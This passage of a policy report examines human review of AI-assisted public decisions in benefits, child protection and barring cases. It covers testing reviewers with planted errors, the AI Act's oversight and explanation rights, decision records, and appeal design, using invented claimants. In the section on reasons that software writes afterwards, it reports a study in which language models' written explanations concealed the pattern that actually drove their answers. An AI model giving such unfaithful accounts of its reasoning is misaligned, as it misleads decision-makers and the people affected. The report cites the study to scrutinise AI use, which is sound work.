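The first flaw is easy to overstate. People do catch errors in some conditions, as the Pittsburgh screeners did when they could still open the families' records. The evidence Green cites is a good reason not to assume that oversight works, but it does not show that oversight cannot work. Under his proposal, an agency could still use human review if it had evidence in its favour.

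Besides accuracy, another reason to involve people in coercive decisions is that they can listen properly and refuse to carry out a cruel rule. Green's argument still applies, though, because an official with five minutes and no real power to disagree can do neither.

Approval also comes before anyone has used the tool on Mrs Harker's case. A summariser that is right 95% of the time might deserve approval and still leave out her neurologist's letter. A competent reviewer then has to find the mistake. An agency therefore needs both institutional oversight and individual review, because they catch different errors.

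Institutions can also treat oversight as a formality. The Dutch city completed an impact assessment and still had no figure for the error rate, which de Troya and colleagues attribute to a likely lack of expertise or resources. In London, Worthy, Horvath and colleagues (2026) found AI oversight boards in only four councils, with three more in progress. A board should ask how many errors the human reviewer catches, because it will not improve matters if it accepts "a human checks every case" as an answer.

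Green is right to place the burden of proof on the agency. An agency that defends a tool by saying that people check its output is making a factual claim about those people, and it can test that claim.

### Requirements that can be tested

Official policies often call for "meaningful" review without defining what would count as a failure. The requirements below are more specific, though the evidence for them varies considerably.

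| Requirement | How to check it | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The official records a view before seeing the AI's | Compare the times of the two entries | Some experimental support |
| The official reads the source documents | Ask for page references to facts missing from the summary | Indirect support from Pittsburgh |
| The official has enough time | Compare caseloads with the time a full reading takes | Research links time pressure to over-reliance |
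| The official has authority to differ | Check whether an override takes effect without a manager's consent | Follows from the purpose of review |
| Overriding carries no penalty | Compare the work, targets and appraisals attached to agreeing and disagreeing | Plausible but largely untested |
| The agency plants test errors | Count how many the reviewers catch | Measures review directly; little evidence on whether it improves review |
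| The agency publishes override rates | Check the published figures against case records | Useful to outsiders, but misleading alone |

Recording a view before seeing the algorithm's recommendation seems the safeguard most likely to change how an official thinks. Green cites research suggesting that people rely less on an algorithm if they have already reached their own conclusion. If Mrs Harker's official has read her records and written "probably qualifies" before seeing a recommendation to refuse, the official has a disagreement to resolve. An official who sees the recommendation first may look only for evidence that supports it.

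The requirement removes much of the time saving, because the official must do the full work before getting any help. People may also stick to their first answer when the AI is right, which raises f. This would be a serious problem in diagnosis, where the AI now often outperforms the doctor. The requirement suits decisions where the tool has not proved more accurate than the staff, or where a wrong output would do exceptional harm.

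It is harder to check whether an official has read the file. Software can log that someone opened an 80-page PDF and scrolled to the end, but not that they understood it. A better test is to give officials files containing an important fact that the summary omits, and see whether their decisions mention it. The Pittsburgh evidence is only indirect, because nobody assigned access to the records at random.

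An agency doesn't need an experiment to check whether officials have the authority to change a result. If they don't, c is zero. But officials who have this authority on paper can lose it in practice if a manager questions them every time they override the system and never when they agree with it. An agency can look for this problem by asking officials anonymously whether they have ever signed a result they thought was wrong.

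Planted errors are the most informative check because the agency knows the right answer. Airport security staff are already tested in a similar way, with software that can insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A welfare department could take closed cases whose correct outcome experts have agreed, give some of them a faulty summary or recommendation, and mix them into the reviewers' work. If staff catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between about 22% and 40%. The department also needs test cases in which the AI is right. Otherwise it would learn how often reviewers catch errors (c) but not how often they reject correct recommendations (f), and would reward reviewers who reject everything.

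Planted errors should never affect a real claim, so the software must stop the test case before anyone sends a letter or makes a payment. Staff should know that tests take place, and managers should use the results mainly to fix the process. If most officials miss the same error, the most likely cause is the screen, the summary or the workload. The planted errors should resemble real ones and include omissions, which are the main weakness of AI summaries. A test made only of obvious blunders would overstate how well officials catch errors.

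Override rates are easier to collect but much harder to interpret. In the first example, the reviewer makes 48 overrides, of which 30 are right and 18 are wrong, and the final error rate is 8.8%. Another reviewer might also make 48 overrides but get only 12 right and 36 wrong. The published override rate would be 4.8% in both cases, although the second reviewer has raised the error rate to 12.4%. Similarly, a low override rate could mean that officials defer to the tool or that the tool is good.

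An agency should therefore publish the override rate together with the results of rechecking a random sample of overrides and agreements. It should break the figures down by ethnicity and disability where the numbers are large enough, since an average hides selective adherence. The rate alone can still help someone argue, as OQ did in the SCHUFA case, that the score was in effect the decision, because a department whose officials depart from the score once in 5,000 cases will struggle to show that they exercise much judgement.

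### How current guidance compares

UK guidance is clearest about who should carry out a review. The ICO's *Human review*, a section of its audit guidance on AI, says reviewers should have appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*, written for employers, adds that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect.

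The ICO has advised that human involvement should usually come after the automated decision and concern the actual outcome, Shoosmiths reports. An official who only types in Mrs Harker's answers is therefore not a reviewer. Officials can still record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, provided they make the final decision after reading it and are free to decide either way.

Work for London's councils separates roles that people often combine under the phrase "human in the loop". The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) studied officers' oversight of AI in *Humans in the Loop* and gave Shoosmiths four situations to consider. An officer may correct a model during training, help choose which tools the council uses, or check outputs in live cases, and a resident may report that an output is wrong. Only checking outputs in live cases is a review of every individual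 decision, and a council with a careful procurement board can still leave its housing officers no time to do it.

Shoosmiths concludes that organisations have a duty to train their human reviewers and assess their quality. A flawed review might technically satisfy the rules on automated decisions, but it would be unlikely to meet the wider duty of accountability in data protection law. The duty to train and assess comes close to requiring a council to test its reviewers, though the council would choose the method and the pass mark.

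The law gives a right to human intervention after a solely automated decision, but Shoosmiths also notes that it does not make clear whether a person must decide the case afresh or may simply correct the inputs and run the software again. A rerun would help Mrs Harker if the system had recorded her nightly seizures as monthly, but if the rule itself were wrong, the software would repeat the mistake.

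Article 14 of the EU AI Act approaches oversight through the design of the system. Providers of high-risk systems must build them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

These duties, like the Act's other high-risk duties, do not apply yet. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

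Article 14 obliges the supplier to make an override possible, even if the system only assists an official. But a supplier can meet that duty while the official's employer discourages overriding. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard if it comes only from a brief mention in a training course. The doctors in Pakistan had learned about AI's limitations and still followed its errors.

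The article contains one stricter rule, for systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The second check is most useful if each person compares the images without knowing what the other concluded. Otherwise the second person may defer to the first, as well as to the software.

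The Act also requires many public bodies to assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before using it, and the assessment must cover human oversight. This resembles the first stage of Green's proposal, but the body only has to describe its oversight measures and does not have to prove that they work. A welfare department could complete the assessment without knowing how many of the system's errors its officials catch.

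## Notice, reasons and records: what a person needs before an appeal is possible

Once a refusal has gone out, someone has to show that it was wrong, and usually only the person refused has a reason to try. Mrs Harker's refusal letter says there is no medical evidence that she has frequent seizures at night, although she sent the department a letter from her neurologist describing them. Nobody read the neurologist's letter, but she naturally assumes that the official read it and did not believe it, so she prepares to defend her honesty.

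She needs four facts to discover this, and each depends on the one before. If she does not know that the department used AI, she will not ask what it produced. If she cannot see the summary, she cannot notice that the letter is missing. She also needs to know whether the official relied on the summary instead of the original records, because the omission matters only if the official did. Finally, she needs the real reason for the refusal, because a missing letter about seizures is irrelevant if the department refused her over her savings.

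She can bring a merits appeal without any of this, by sending the letter again and arguing that she qualifies, but she may not realise that she needs to resend it. A parent or patient with no merits appeal is worse off, because they have to show what was wrong with how the official decided. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or taking legal action.

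### The duty to give reasons

English law has no general duty to give reasons for every public decision, but many statutes impose one, and courts add one where fairness requires it. In *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), a planning case, the House of Lords held that reasons can be brief but must let the reader understand why the decision was made and what the decision-maker concluded on the main points in dispute. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a welfare agency must give notice, with its reasons, before it stops someone's benefit.

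These duties apply whether or not an official used AI, so they are broader than anything in data protection law. Their weakness is that they cover the grounds of the decision but little of how the official worked. "Your records show one seizure a month" looks like an adequate reason but does not reveal that "your records" means a one-page summary.

If Mrs Harker's case reaches judicial review, the department will owe the court a duty of candour, which requires it to explain openly how it reached the decision. Lewin and Clapp expect public lawyers to encounter an "AI duty of candour" within a year. But an explanation given in court comes too late to help someone decide whether to sue.

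Lewin and Clapp also suggest that public bodies publish a statement of which AI systems they use, when and why. They tentatively add a commitment to notify the people affected. One difficulty is deciding which uses need a notice, since some, such as spellchecking, do not. In its guidance, the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England, asks people to declare when they have used AI in their evidence to draft or substantially rewrite text, produce a summary or analysis, or generate or alter images. A department could apply the same test to its own use of AI, and would then have to tell Mrs Harker about both the summary and the drafted letter.

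### Explaining a score without publishing the formula

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The CJEU interpreted this right on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the agency's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the agency relied on trade secrecy.

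The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

For Mrs Harker, such an explanation might read: "If we had recorded your seizures as nightly instead of monthly, your score would have been 40 instead of 78." She could compare that with her claim form in a minute, without seeing any code.

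Trade secrets do not automatically override a person's right of access, and national law cannot make them do so. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests to decide how much the person may see. Under a similar procedure, a judge could at least have examined the COMPAS formula before sentencing Eric Loomis.

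Like Article 22, this right does not help Mrs Harker if an official really weighed the evidence. UK courts may consider the judgment but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act is more useful to her because it omits the word "solely". *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, gives the current text. The right applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

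An official who reads a score and signs a refusal can therefore owe an explanation. It is unsettled how much the official must have relied on the score. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that an employment system makes decisions even where a person formally decides but "significantly relies" on its output. A court might read Article 86 the same way. A department could still argue that its official gave the score little weight and so did not decide on the basis of it, and Mrs Harker would need the explanation to answer that argument.

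The type of tool matters too. The AI Act Service Desk's *Essential Services* page gives the Commission's draft examples for public benefits:

| Tool | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Recommends to a case handler whether to grant a benefit | Yes |
| Prioritises who receives limited hours of home care | Yes |
| Flags a claim as possible fraud for a person to investigate | Yes |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim | Yes |
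| Summarises medical reports that the case handler must review | No |
| Summarises an interview that the case handler attended and can check | No |

Mrs Harker could therefore ask about the score but perhaps not about the summary, although she lost the benefit because of the summary. The Commission exempts medical summaries on the assumption that the official also reviews the relevant information in the reports. But an official is least likely to review a page that the summary leaves out, so the justification for the exemption is weakest in the cases where a claimant needs an explanation. The Commission's examples are drafts and do not bind the courts.

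EU or national law can also restrict the right, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published the view that the article may have little practical effect because the GDPR already provides a right to an explanation. This is a fair point about fully automated credit scoring, but it is less convincing for public decisions that an official signs, because the GDPR right usually does not cover them.

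People can't ask for an explanation of AI's role in a decision unless they know it was used. Article 26(11) of the Act requires organisations to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or assist in making, decisions about them. Because it includes the word "assist", this is one of the few notice duties that clearly cover AI-assisted decisions.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the notice duty along with other high-risk duties, but it did not mention Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) had told the public that this right would apply from 2 August 2026, and on a literal reading it now does.

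But the right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat both the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk and "the corresponding obligations" as postponed. So people probably cannot enforce Article 86 before December 2027, and perhaps not before August 2030 for systems that public authorities already use.

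### Public registers and freedom of information

The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard provides public information about tools, not notice to individuals about their cases. Departments fill in a standard form covering what a tool does, who supplies it, what data it uses and how people oversee it, and the government publishes the completed form. Central departments have had to take part since 2024, but progress was slow at first. A parliamentary committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. The DBS's record of its barring summary tool is a good example of an informative record.

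A teaching assistant could not learn from even a perfect record whether the DBS had used the tool on their own referral, or what the summary said. A record is most useful to lawyers, journalists and advice charities, who can use it to work out which questions to ask.

Departments do not always publish details of their AI tools in time to help someone who has a deadline for appealing. Someone asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most UK benefits, for a list of the AI tools it planned to put on the public register. The department refused, saying it would publish the information later. The ICO (2025) rejected that argument in September 2025 and gave the department 30 days to disclose the list, apart from entries already public.

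Winning a freedom of information case may not produce the information either. In *Lotz v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), Mr Lotz asked about the algorithm that set the order in which the DWP told people to move to Universal Credit. The First-tier Tribunal allowed his appeal on 9 July because the department held more information than the Commissioner had accepted. But it also found that retrieving this information would exceed the legal cost limit, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner*. Poor record-keeping can therefore give a department a lawful reason to withhold information, by making it too expensive to retrieve.

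The fullest judgment on this subject is the First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026). In April 2022 Hurfurt, a researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked the Department for Work and Pensions for the data protection impact assessments behind its anti-fraud AI, in which an organisation sets out the risks of using people's data and how it will reduce them. The department first withheld all five assessments, then released redacted versions and disclosed more during the hearing. The tribunal dismissed his appeal on 3 March 2026, almost four years after the request.

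The tribunal criticised the department nonetheless. The assessments failed to separate risks to claimants from risks to the department's own systems, and they contained so much material that did not belong in them that the rest would have been meaningless if extracted. The department's public privacy charter said the department used AI to help detect fraud and error, but the tribunal found the charter potentially confusing and inadequate, which strengthened the case for disclosure. The 20 million people covered by a notice like that can learn from it that AI might affect them, but not whether it did.

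The department won because criminals could use the withheld details, alone or combined with other information, to make false claims. The tribunal gave no significant weight to the department's own opinion. It also noted that the two fraud cases put before it involved stolen identities and forged documents, with no sign that the fraudsters had inside knowledge of how the DWP processed data.

Another part of its reasoning is less persuasive. The tribunal accepted that the public has an interest in understanding how government uses AI, but observed that staff examine every flagged case and that the department does not use protected characteristics, such as race, when processing data. However, a staff check does not show that the flags are fair, and a model can disadvantage an ethnic group without using ethnicity as an input. The tribunal also said that most of the redacted text had nothing to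 do with bias or automated decisions; if so, Hurfurt lost little from the redactions.

### A duty to notify that nobody can enforce

North Carolina has told its agencies to notify people about AI but has given those people no way to insist on being notified. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) read 49 AI governance documents, 31 of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council. They asked what someone affected by a state decision could actually do under these rules on 8 September 2026.

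Under the state's Responsible Use Framework, an agency "shall provide notice to those who may be impacted" by its use of AI. By its own terms, however, the framework creates no enforceable right against the state. An agency that sends no notice breaks an internal rule, but the person it failed to notify cannot complain of a breach because the agency owes them no duty to notify.

Gaikwad and colleagues found that no AI-specific right to challenge or correct a state decision was in effect. A roadmap published in July 2026 recommends a public feedback mechanism by December 2026, disclosure of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027 and staff to whom agencies can escalate problems by December 2027. These recommendations are not binding. According to the roadmap, AI does not make final benefits decisions. This keeps an official responsible but gives claimants no new way to complain.

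People refused public assistance in North Carolina can still read their case file and use the ordinary appeal process, which goes from a county hearing to a state hearing and then to the courts. This narrows the finding, which also depends on the documents the researchers chose. Those did not include a 2026 bill or the state's 2026 budget act. But as Gaikwad and colleagues point out, someone who does not know that AI was involved has little reason to raise it on appeal.

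They describe a similar gap in federal policy. A 2024 memorandum required federal agencies to offer notice, an opt-out, human review and an appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the appeal and human oversight but dropped the notice and the opt-out, so an agency could comply by offering an appeal to people it had never told about the AI.

Gaikwad and colleagues propose turning the notice duty into a right, and suggest Colorado's new law as one model. From January 2027, that law will give consumers notice, correction and human review, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. An enforceable duty in a benefits statute would be stronger, because a tribunal could treat a missing notice as a defect in the decision.

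### A model decision record

A register describes a tool, and a refusal letter describes a result. Mrs Harker needs something in between that describes what happened to her file. The department could attach a one-page record to every significant AI-assisted decision:

| Entry | Mrs Harker's record |
|---|---|
| Tools and versions | Summary tool 3.2; risk model 1.8; letter-drafting tool 2.0. Each has its number in the public register. |
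| Inputs | Claim form and 80 pages of medical records. The summary tool could not read pages 47 to 51. |
| Output | Summary: "Epilepsy, about one seizure a month." Risk score: 78 out of 100. Draft letter: refuse. Full copies attached. |
| Official's own assessment, before seeing the output | "The form describes seizures most nights. She probably qualifies if the medical evidence agrees." |
| What the official read | The claim form, the summary, and pages 3, 12 and 60 of the records. |
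| Disagreement | The official first leaned towards granting the claim, and changed their mind after reading the summary. |
| Reasons | "I found no medical evidence of frequent seizures at night." |
| Responsible official | Name or staff number, and how to ask for a correction. |

The neurologist's letter is on page 48. From this record, Mrs Harker can see in a few minutes, without understanding AI, that the software could not read the letter, that the official did not open it, and that she was refused because it was treated as missing. The official might also have noticed the unreadable pages while completing the record, and then Mrs Harker would not have needed to appeal.

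The software can fill in the first three rows, and the official only has to write a few sentences. The department must save a copy of the summary, because suppliers update language models and the same file may produce a different summary next month. It should also keep an accurate record of what the official read. If managers punish officials for admitting that they skipped most of a file, officials will soon record that they read every file in full. The department can catch the more obvious false entries by checking software logs of which pages an official opened.

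Many claimants will not read a table like this one, so the refusal letter should say in plain words that software summarised the medical records, that it could not read five pages and that the claimant can ask an official to look at them. If a carer, advocate or lawyer is acting for the claimant, the department should send that person the record too.

In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that individual members of the public should not be responsible for recognising and challenging harmful AI. This is a good objection to relying on notices alone, since they leave the work to people who may be ill or frightened. But an ombudsman, auditor or tribunal can also use the record of the decision. Without it, they would have to reconstruct what the official saw, perhaps months later.

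### Children, informants and fraud

Some entries in a record could put a person in danger. If a father learns that a tool processed "a call from the school on Monday", he may work out which teacher reported him. In *D v NSPCC* (1977), a mother wanted to know who had wrongly accused her of mistreating her baby. The House of Lords allowed the NSPCC, a children's charity, to keep its informant's identity secret because people might otherwise stop reporting abuse. UK data protection law also lets a council withhold social work records if disclosing them would be likely to cause serious harm to the child or someone else.

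Explaining a risk score might also disclose private information about other people. The child protection tool in Pittsburgh, for example, draws on records about everyone connected with a household, so a full explanation of a mother's score might reveal her brother's criminal record or psychiatric treatment.

The council can still give the parent most of the record despite these limits. The name of the tool, its version, the fact that an official saw a score and what that official then did will rarely identify an informant. The council can remove the dangerous details from the parent's copy, say that it has done so, and give the complete version to the court. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment uses the same method for trade secrets. But withholding details makes a case harder to argue. When the tribunal heard part of Hurfurt's case in private and gave him only an outline, he had to argue "by inference"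 about documents he had not seen. A parent facing the loss of a child should have an independent lawyer who can see the whole record, even if that lawyer cannot share all of it.

The most helpful kind of explanation also makes fraud harder to detect. An honest claimant who is told "Your claim would not have been flagged if your rent had been below £900" knows which figure to check, but a fraudster can use the same information to avoid being flagged. A department has a good case for keeping such thresholds secret, and for delaying notice while it investigates.

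That argument does not apply to the evidence behind a refusal. A flag is a reason to look at a claim, but to refuse it, the official must have found something, such as undeclared earnings. The claimant can see and answer that finding without learning what triggered the flag. Disclosing that the software failed to read Mrs Harker's pages 47 to 51 would not help a criminal gang either. Departments should separate the two kinds of information when they write their documents, which the DWP failed to do with its impact assessments.

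### Reasons that software wrote afterwards

A record is useful for an appeal only if it gives the actual reasons for the decision. An official can click "refuse" and let the drafting tool write three fluent paragraphs of justification, including arguments the official never considered. Mrs Harker would then have to argue against reasons that played no part in the decision.

Asking the model to explain its answer does not solve this. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. The models tested are now old, but the experiment shows why a plausible explanation is poor evidence of what produced an answer.

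English courts already distrust reasons that appear late. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a council refused to house a family and later gave the court a different reason from the one in its letter. The Court of Appeal held that officials may clarify their reasons afterwards but generally may not replace them. A letter that software writes after the official has decided raises the same concern, but the claimant has no earlier version to compare it with.

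The official should write down the decisive reason before using the drafting tool, even if it is only one sentence, and the department should keep that note with the final letter. The tool can then improve the wording or translate it, but if the letter contains a new ground, it should go back to the official. A department can also test the tool by giving it the same file twice, first with an instruction to refuse the claim and then with an instruction to grant it. If both letters are equally convincing, a well-written refusal is not evidence that anyone considered the claim properly.

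## How a right of appeal can attach to a decision dominated by human judgement

A good record of how an official used AI is of little use to someone who has no one to appeal to. Mrs Harker can take her record to a tribunal because benefits law gives her a merits appeal. Many people affected by a decision dominated by human judgement have no such right. To create one, a legislature would have to decide what triggers the appeal, what the person can argue and what happens while they wait for the outcome.

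### Three triggers tested on one family

Dana Price, another invented example, lives in an English town with her six-year-old son, Leo. His school tells the council that he is often hungry and once had a bruise on his arm. The council's software gives the family a risk score of 88 out of 100, and a language model summarises the file. The summary lists three police visits to the flat for domestic violence, but all three concerned the previous tenant. A social worker reads the summary, visits twice and finds Ms Price evasive about a former partner. Professionals then meet at a child protection conference, which parents usually attend. They think Leo is likely to suffer significant harm and put him on a child protection plan, so social workers will check on him regularly.

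Leo stays at home, but the plan could count against his mother if the council later asks a court to remove him. English law gives her no merits appeal against the plan, though she can complain or seek judicial review.

If Parliament created a right of appeal limited to solely automated decisions, as the UK's four data protection safeguards are, Ms Price could not use it, because a social worker visited her and a conference discussed the case. In other cases, a council could avoid appeals by adding a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends. The family would then have to use figures the council holds to prove that the reviewer's role was nominal. Relying on the SCHUFA judgment presents the same difficulty.

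Parliament could instead allow an appeal whenever AI output materially influenced the decision, meaning that a different output might reasonably have led to a different result. A nominal human reviewer would not defeat this right, but the two sides would argue about whether the output had influenced the decision. The social worker may sincerely say that her visits convinced her, as Eric Loomis's judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But she had read about the police visits before she knocked on the door, and may have taken Ms Price's hesitation as a sign of fear. Neither she nor Ms Price can prove how much the summary mattered.

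The law could put the burden of proof on the council. If the decision-maker had received an AI output about the person, a tribunal would presume that it influenced the decision. The council could rebut this with evidence such as a view the social worker recorded before seeing it. This is fair because the council holds the evidence. However, it would give staff a reason not to record their use of AI, and some asylum officials have already used chatbots without permission. It would also treat similar families differently. If a clerk had confused the two tenants without using AI, the plan would be just as wrong, but Ms Price would have no appeal.

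If every serious decision carried a right of appeal, nobody would have to prove anything about AI to use it, and adding a reviewer or hiding the software would not affect that right. The council might still describe the plan as voluntary support to avoid an appeal, so the statute would have to name the decisions it covers or define seriousness by a decision's effects.

| An appeal is available when | What Ms Price must prove | How a council could avoid it |
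|---|---|---|
| Software decided alone | That the professionals' part was a formality | Add a nominal reviewer |
| AI materially influenced the decision | That the summary or score mattered, unless the law presumes it | Deny relying on the AI, or leave it off the record |
| The decision is serious | Nothing about AI | Describe the decision as minor or voluntary |

A right of appeal against every serious decision suits child protection best, although it costs the most. Ms Price would get a hearing whether or not AI influenced the decision, but its influence would affect what the council must disclose and repair. If the council disclosed nothing, a tribunal might correct Leo's case but never learn that the software confuses tenants. Limiting appeals to decisions that AI materially influenced would save less money as AI spreads, because almost every file would eventually qualify and each would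 involve an argument about proof. If a legislature refuses to pay for general appeals, this limit is the next best choice, provided the council bears the burden of proof.

### What the appellant can argue

Wrong data is the easiest ground for Ms Price, because the police log would show who lived in the flat on each date. She might also argue that the tool was unsuitable, for example if its developers built the score to decide which reports to investigate and nobody tested it for decisions about plans. She would struggle to prove that without an expert, so the council should have to show that it tested the tool for this use. Thirdly, she could argue undue reliance if the social worker accepted the summary without opening the police records.

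She may also think the professionals judged the case wrongly. Even if every fact were right and the social worker had read every page, the risk to Leo might not justify a plan. Disputes over human-dominated decisions are often really about this kind of judgement.

If she could appeal only against faults in the AI, she could win and still be left with the same plan. The tribunal would find that the summary was wrong and the council would delete the police visits from it, but a new conference could reimpose the plan because she had seemed evasive. A tribunal that can review the judgement itself can ask whether the remaining evidence is enough to justify the plan. The grounds concerning AI are still useful because they identify faults that may affect other families.

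### Barring appeals and the judgement they leave out

UK law already has an appeal that covers facts but excludes judgement. If the DBS bars a teaching assistant from working with children, the assistant can appeal to the Upper Tribunal under section 4 of the *Safeguarding Vulnerable Groups Act 2006*. The appeal works as follows:

1. The assistant asks the tribunal for permission to appeal.
2. The tribunal considers whether the DBS made a mistake of law, or a mistake in a finding of fact on which it based the decision. If it did neither, the tribunal must confirm the bar.
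3. If there was a mistake, the tribunal either orders the DBS to take the assistant off the list or sends the case back for a new decision. It can make its own findings of fact, which the DBS must then use.
4. If the case goes back, the assistant comes off the list until the DBS decides again, unless the tribunal directs otherwise.

Under subsection (3), whether it is "appropriate" to bar someone is not a question of law or fact, so a mistake about it is not a ground of appeal.

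Suppose an AI summary describes two incidents in which the assistant grabbed a pupil, although the file records only one, and the DBS imposes a bar because the behaviour was repeated. The tribunal can correct that error. Suppose instead that the summary is accurate, but opens with a vivid account of the incident and leaves twelve years of good references to the last line. The caseworker decides a bar is appropriate, while a colleague who had read the references first would have closed the case. The summary may have changed the result, but no finding of fact is wrong, so the assistant would probably lose an appeal.

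The tribunal can take a broad view of what counts as a fact. In *PF v Disclosure and Barring Service* (2020), which settled how it approaches these challenges, it held that a mistake of fact can be an omission as well as a false statement. This matters for AI summaries because their worst errors are often omissions. In another case, the DBS had barred a night support worker for sleeping on duty. The Upper Tribunal agreed that she had slept, but found that the DBS was wrong about whether she had meant to and how she responded afterwards. Much of the judgement about whether someone is dangerous depends on facts like these. Before the tribunal could rule on whether the bar was proportionate, the DBS reviewed the case itself and removed her from the lists.

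An appellant can also argue that a bar is so unreasonable or disproportionate that it amounts to a mistake of law. In February 2024, the Upper Tribunal gave one woman permission to argue this. Proving it is harder than persuading a tribunal that the DBS made the wrong choice.

The chance to answer the DBS before it decides is therefore more important. In *SM v Disclosure and Barring Service*, the Upper Tribunal linked fair procedure to the lack of any appeal on appropriateness, and noted that the DBS can extend the eight-week response period for good reason. If caseworkers have an AI summary, the DBS should send it to the person at this stage, while they can still dispute its emphasis. A later request to reopen the case offers less protection because, as the tribunal explained in *XY v DBS* (2026), the person can appeal a decision made after a full review but not a refusal to conduct one.

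There is a reasonable case for leaving the judgement to the DBS, because its caseworkers compare many referrals, whereas a tribunal hears from the person whose career is at stake and rarely from the children who might be at risk. But the specialist members who sit with the judge in these appeals could give weight to the DBS's view without having to accept it. For Ms Price, an appeal like this would remove the three police visits but leave the conference's view of the remaining risk unchanged.

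### Who decides, and when they see the AI's output

Another manager at the council could reconsider the plan within days, but would work with the same policies and software, and might share the council's wish to avoid embarrassment. Benefit claims allow a rough comparison between internal and independent review. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is the main disability benefit for working-age adults in England and Wales, and claimants must ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider a decision before they can appeal. According to the official statistics in *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), the department changed the award in 16% of the reconsiderations it completed for first decisions made between 2021 and 2025. Tribunals overturned the decision in 65% of the appeals they heard.

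The two groups differ because people with strong cases may be more likely to continue, and some may bring new evidence, so the gap does not measure how unfair internal reviewers are. The gap is still a good reason not to make internal review the last step. Ms Price's appeal should go to a judge sitting with someone who has worked in child protection and has no connection with the council.

The panel should write down a provisional view based on the school's report, the police log and what Ms Price says before it sees the score or the summary, as a careful first reviewer would. It should then see both, because it cannot judge whether there was undue reliance on them otherwise. It should not use a new summary from the council's tool to prepare for the hearing.

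### Deadlines, help and the period before the hearing

If Ms Price has one month from the conference to appeal, the deadline may pass before she learns that the summary mentioned police visits. The month should run from the day she receives the decision record, and the tribunal should accept a late appeal if she has a good reason for the delay.

Tribunals need deadlines too. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that benefit appeals disposed of in the three months to June 2026 had taken an average of 37 weeks. Asylum and protection appeals had taken 72 weeks, 12 weeks longer than in July to September 2025 (*Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, 2025). Professionals normally review a new child protection plan within three months. After 37 weeks, Leo's plan might have ended, or the council might already have gone to court, so his mother needs a hearing within weeks.

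She also needs someone to help her. In *JHB v The Disclosure and Barring Service* (2024), a man represented himself against a senior barrister and lost. A lawyer might not have changed the result, but few people could cross-examine an official about a language model. *Contesting automated decision making in legal practice* (King's College London and BIICL, 2021) records that workshop participants also stressed how difficult such claims are and how much more power the other side usually has. Many appellants are also ill. A psychiatric disorder is the main recorded condition for 39% of people who receive PIP under the normal rules.

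An unpaid fee can end an appeal before anyone considers it. In the same three months of 2026, 17% of the cases closed by the immigration and asylum tribunal ended because nobody had paid the fee, up from 9% a year earlier. An appeal against a child protection plan should be free, and an independent advocate should be able to start it for parents who cannot do so themselves.

The United States spares some patients one of these steps. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare, the public health cover for older and some disabled people. If a patient appeals to the insurer and loses, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, so the patient does not have to fill in another form.

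Whether to suspend the decision during an appeal depends on which mistake would do more harm. For a disability benefit, that favours continuing payments. A barred person normally stays on the list until the tribunal finds a mistake, which protects children but may end a career that should have continued. For Leo, suspending every visit could be dangerous, so the visits could continue while the council marks the police reports as disputed and makes sure no other agency relies on them.

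### Few people appeal, and many of them win

The official statistics do not separate AI-assisted decisions from others, but they show how people use appeals. Claimants appealed to a tribunal against only 7% of the 3.6 million first decisions on PIP that followed an assessment between 2021 and 2025. Tribunals overturned 3% of all those decisions at a hearing. The department conceded another 19% of the appeals before a hearing.

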